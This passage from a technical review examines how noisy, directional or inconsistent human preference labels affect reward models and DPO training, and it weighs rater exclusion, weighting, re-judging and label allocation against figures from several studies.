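Swapping labels changed how the models ranked responses, as well as shrinking the margins between them. Smaller margins alone do little harm. If every gap halved, a developer could train the same chatbot by also halving the penalty for moving away from its starting point. But with 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean one. Since its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The scores also correlated more strongly with length, at 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped,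 compared with 0.16 for the clean model.

HH-RLHF contained errors before anyone swapped labels. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and raters. That estimate may be too low, because 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% if every pair had a right answer and both groups erred independently at the same rate.

### Close pairs and best-of-N selection

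Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, selecting them by margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model then disagreed with the clean one on 40% of test pairs. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins produced only 23% disagreement.

This result is surprising because the Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite. Swapping every label on a pair that splits 52 to 48 barely changes the split, while doing the same to a pair that splits 95 to 5 reverses a strong preference. Wu's description of the method does not specify how the margins were calculated, so the result is hard to interpret, and a project should wait for a replication before relying on it. Real inconsistency on close pairs is also milder, because a rater who guesses gets half of the labels wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

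The last test was best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. A chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked one response per prompt, and the clean reward model then scored the picks. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 points higher than random picks. This gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% it was zero.

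Each model's own score for its pick kept rising as N grew, even at 50%. This was bound to happen because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32, so a developer who watches only that score will miss the problem. The gain of 0.335 is probably an overestimate, because the clean model both selected the responses and judged them. Wu acknowledges that the experiment did not include full reinforcement learning.

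### Errors that share a direction

Suppose again that 10% of labels flip. If the flips are random, a 90% preference appears as 82%. If they all fall on the one sixth of pairs in which the better response is much longer, then 60% of the labels on those pairs flip, and a 90% preference appears as 42%. The reward model then learns to favour the worse response in those pairs. More labels will make the 42% estimate more precise, but they won't raise it above 50%.

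Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error on HH-RLHF by flipping some labels either at random or to favour shorter responses. They then trained a chatbot on the labels using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model, and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips that favour short responses |
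|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels in one direction lowered accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. The individual figures are noisy, since accuracy in the right-hand column was lower at 10% than at 30%, but the difference between the columns is large throughout.

Methods that tolerate random noise may not help with directional flips. Cho and colleagues found that one of them, Dr. DPO, did worse than ordinary DPO once these flips reached 20%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead uses features such as length to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. But raters who prefer short answers produce the same pattern as raters who pick them out of laziness. To tell them apart, a project needs outside evidence, such as expert judgements of pairs in which the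 longer answer is better.

### Does dropping inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harmfulness. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (2026), which has 100 ratings for each of 150 prompts. Many of the prompts were chosen because people were likely to disagree about them. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher on the 100-point scale.

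The figure of 18.6% seems too high, apparently because it counts two comparisons. In the appendix, verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the researchers used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Only the sum, 28, comes close to 18.6% of 150.

The inconsistency measure is a bigger problem because it does not use repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of a rater's scores by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. But the prompts range from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a careful rater should vary their scores within a theme. A rater who scores every self-harm prompt at 100 will look more consistent than one who distinguishes a request for help from a request for instructions.

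The scale's upper limit can also make strict raters look consistent. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts on a severe theme at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five on a mild theme at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict rater sees the same differences but adds 30 points to every score, up to the limit of 100, so the severe prompts get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The inconsistency ratio on the severe theme is 0.27 for the lenient rater and 0.04 for the strict one.

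Dividing by each rater's own variance partly corrects for this. On the mild theme the strict rater's ratio is 0.48 and the lenient rater's is still 0.27, so their averages over both themes are nearly equal. The artefact is therefore serious only if severe themes supply most of the ratios. It could explain part of the link between consistency and harsh scores, but we can't tell how much from the published averages. The researchers could easily check this with repeated prompts by comparing strict and lenient raters on those that both had placed near the middle of the scale.

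Even if the link is real, harsher judgements are not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve a reward model. Raters may also be the wrong target, because in the study's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in inconsistency, and lasting differences between raters for only 11%. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a project could not use them to screen out inconsistent people at hiring.

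### Excluding and weighting raters

The gain from excluding a rater depends on how bad the rater is. Suppose ten raters supply 100 labels each, and nine of them make errors on 10% of pairs. If the tenth labels at random, the 1,000 labels carry as much information about close pairs as 518 error-free ones. Dropping the tenth rater raises this to 576. If the tenth rater instead errs on 30% of pairs, the labels are equivalent to 578 error-free ones with that rater and 576 without, so excluding the rater doesn't help.

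Weighting is gentler. The best weight for a rater with error rate e is proportional to 1 − 2e. In the second case, this gives the tenth rater half the weight of the others and raises the value of the labels from 578 to 592, a gain of about 2%. If raters share the same favourites and differ only in how often they slip, a project can calculate the weight from the retest rate:

weight = √(2 × retest rate − 1)

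A retest rate of 82% gives a weight of 0.8, a rate of 58% gives 0.4, and a rate of 50% gives 0. But a retest rate estimated from only 20 repeats is so imprecise that errors in the weights could easily cancel a gain of 2%. With so little data, a project does better to exclude raters who are clearly guessing and weight the rest equally.

*RobotEQ 3.0* weights each participant by the raw share of their selections that did not change. Its ten participants selected an average of 2.24 out of five robot actions, so someone who chose at random would repeat about half of their decisions and get a weight of about 0.5. The weighting can therefore do little to suppress noise. The paper uses it only to average test scores across participants, not to train a model, and does not test whether it improves the results.

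A project could also weight labels by confidence. AISI lists as an open research question whether to give less weight to a rater's unsure choices or to people whose confidence is poorly calibrated. The possible gain is larger here. If a rater feels sure about half her choices, and is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest, the best weights increase the information in her labels by 36%. This assumes that her confidence separates her good choices from her bad ones. But raters tend to be surest on easy pairs, so the weights shift training away from the close pairs that strong chatbots increasingly produce.

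### When weighting silences a minority

Suppose 80% of raters prefer a detailed answer to a certain kind of question, the other 20% prefer a brief one, and everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time. Detailed answers then get 74% of the labels. A project that weights raters by their agreement with the majority will give the minority a weight of zero, or a negative weight that reverses their labels. The share for detailed answers then rises to 90%, which makes the data look cleaner, but the data no longer reflect what a fifth of the raters prefer.

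Weighting by retest rate avoids this in the example, since both groups repeat 82% of their choices. It can still underweight a minority whose members are less consistent for another reason, such as reading in a second language or receiving more of the close pairs. In the harm ratings, the raters who counted as inconsistent were also more permissive, so removing them would make the pool stricter, whether or not it reduced the noise.

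Before excluding raters, a project can therefore compare their choices with the other raters' choices on the same pairs. If they are only careless, their choices should lean the same way as the others', but less strongly. If they lean the other way on particular kinds of pair, and make the same choices when shown those pairs again, they have a different preference. The project then has to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow, and it can't use reliability statistics to make that decision.

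Some training methods address the same problem without any record of the rater. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the trained model disagrees with it. A weight of 0 reverses the label. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the method performed as well as it did with fewer flips, and better than ordinary DPO did on clean labels. The result is promising for random errors. But a sincere minority choice can look just like a flipped label, and the proof that the method works assumes an initial model that already tends to favor the correct choices. If most raters share a bias, the method may reverse the labels of the few who don't.

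### Retraining raters and re-judging pairs

Retraining makes most sense for raters who repeat their choices but apply the wrong criteria, since more labels from them will only repeat the error. It is less useful for raters who are guessing on pairs with no clear winner. The evidence for retraining is indirect, because no study here compares reward models built before and after retraining the raters. Training did improve forecasters' accuracy, and OpenAI's researchers agreed far more often on summaries after discussing them. Because inconsistency varied so much between themes, rewriting unclear criteria may be worth trying before retraining raters.

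Re-judging has a firmer basis, because a single label often cannot reveal an error. Luo and colleagues prove this for an ideal case in which the true gap between the responses is known and a label is equally likely to be sound or flipped. The smallest possible error rate in deciding which it is equals

1 / (1 + e^gap)

where the gap is positive. With a gap of 1, even the best method misclassifies 27% of labels, and with a gap of 3 it misclassifies 5%. On pairs with no gap it can only guess.

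Re-judging is therefore most efficient on clear pairs with surprising labels. Suppose 10% of labels flip at random. On a pair where 95% of raters would prefer B, a label for A is an error 68% of the time. On a pair where only 60% would prefer B, a label for A is an error 14% of the time, and usually reflects a real minority choice. A reward model can help find the surprising labels, as it can with golden questions.

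The second rater should not know the first label or the reward model's prediction. The project should also get second ratings for some labels that agree with the reward model. If it rechecks only labels that conflict with the model, it will correct errors in one direction only and reinforce any bias the model has already learned.

### More labels per pair, or more pairs

Suppose each rater is independently right 75% of the time. A majority of three is then right 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25). But the second and third raters could have labelled two new pairs instead. By the measure of information used above, single labels on three different pairs are worth 0.75 of a clean label in total, while the majority verdict on one pair is worth 0.47. New pairs also expose the reward model to more kinds of request.

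Li and colleagues tested this trade-off by training AI judges on 50,000 labels, divided among either 50,000 pairs with one label each or 5,000 pairs with ten each. With single labels and a reward based on the Brier score, a judge built on Gemma matched the majority on 87.1% of test pairs, compared with 83.1% for ten labels per pair. For a judge built on Qwen, the figures were 85.8% and 82.6%.

The researchers credit the greater variety of prompts, but the training methods also differed. The judges with single labels learned by reinforcement learning, and the others by imitating target answers. When the researchers used a logarithmic reward instead, the Qwen judge matched the majority on 82.4% of pairs, no better than with ten labels per pair. The choice of reward therefore mattered about as much as the allocation of labels.

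Gemini also took the place of human raters here, and real raters may make the same errors more often. On a separate test with human labels, the single-label judges trained with the Brier reward beat the best ten-label judges by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 pairs. The finding supports spreading labels over many pairs when new pairs are easy to produce. It supports this less when a chatbot takes hours to produce each response, or for a test set, where a perfect judge would score 75% against single labels and 84% against the majority label.

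Even a project that prefers to collect one label per item needs a small subset of items labelled again, some by the same rater and some by a different one. Without these, if a reward model fails to predict 28% of the labels, researchers cannot tell whether individual raters change their answers, raters disagree with each other, or the model has missed something.

Repeating items adds a modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough for a reliable individual estimate, which is optimistic for choices between two responses. Pooling the repeats from all raters gives a much more precise estimate. If a project reserves 2,500 of its 50,000 labels and splits them equally between repeats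 and second opinions, the margin of error on the overall retest rate is about 2 percentage points.

That is precise enough to catch a problem that would barely change reward-model accuracy. If raters with a 10% error rate began to make more mistakes, equivalent to flipping another 10% of their labels at random, their retest rate would fall from 82% to about 70%. In Wu's experiment, flips on that scale lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.
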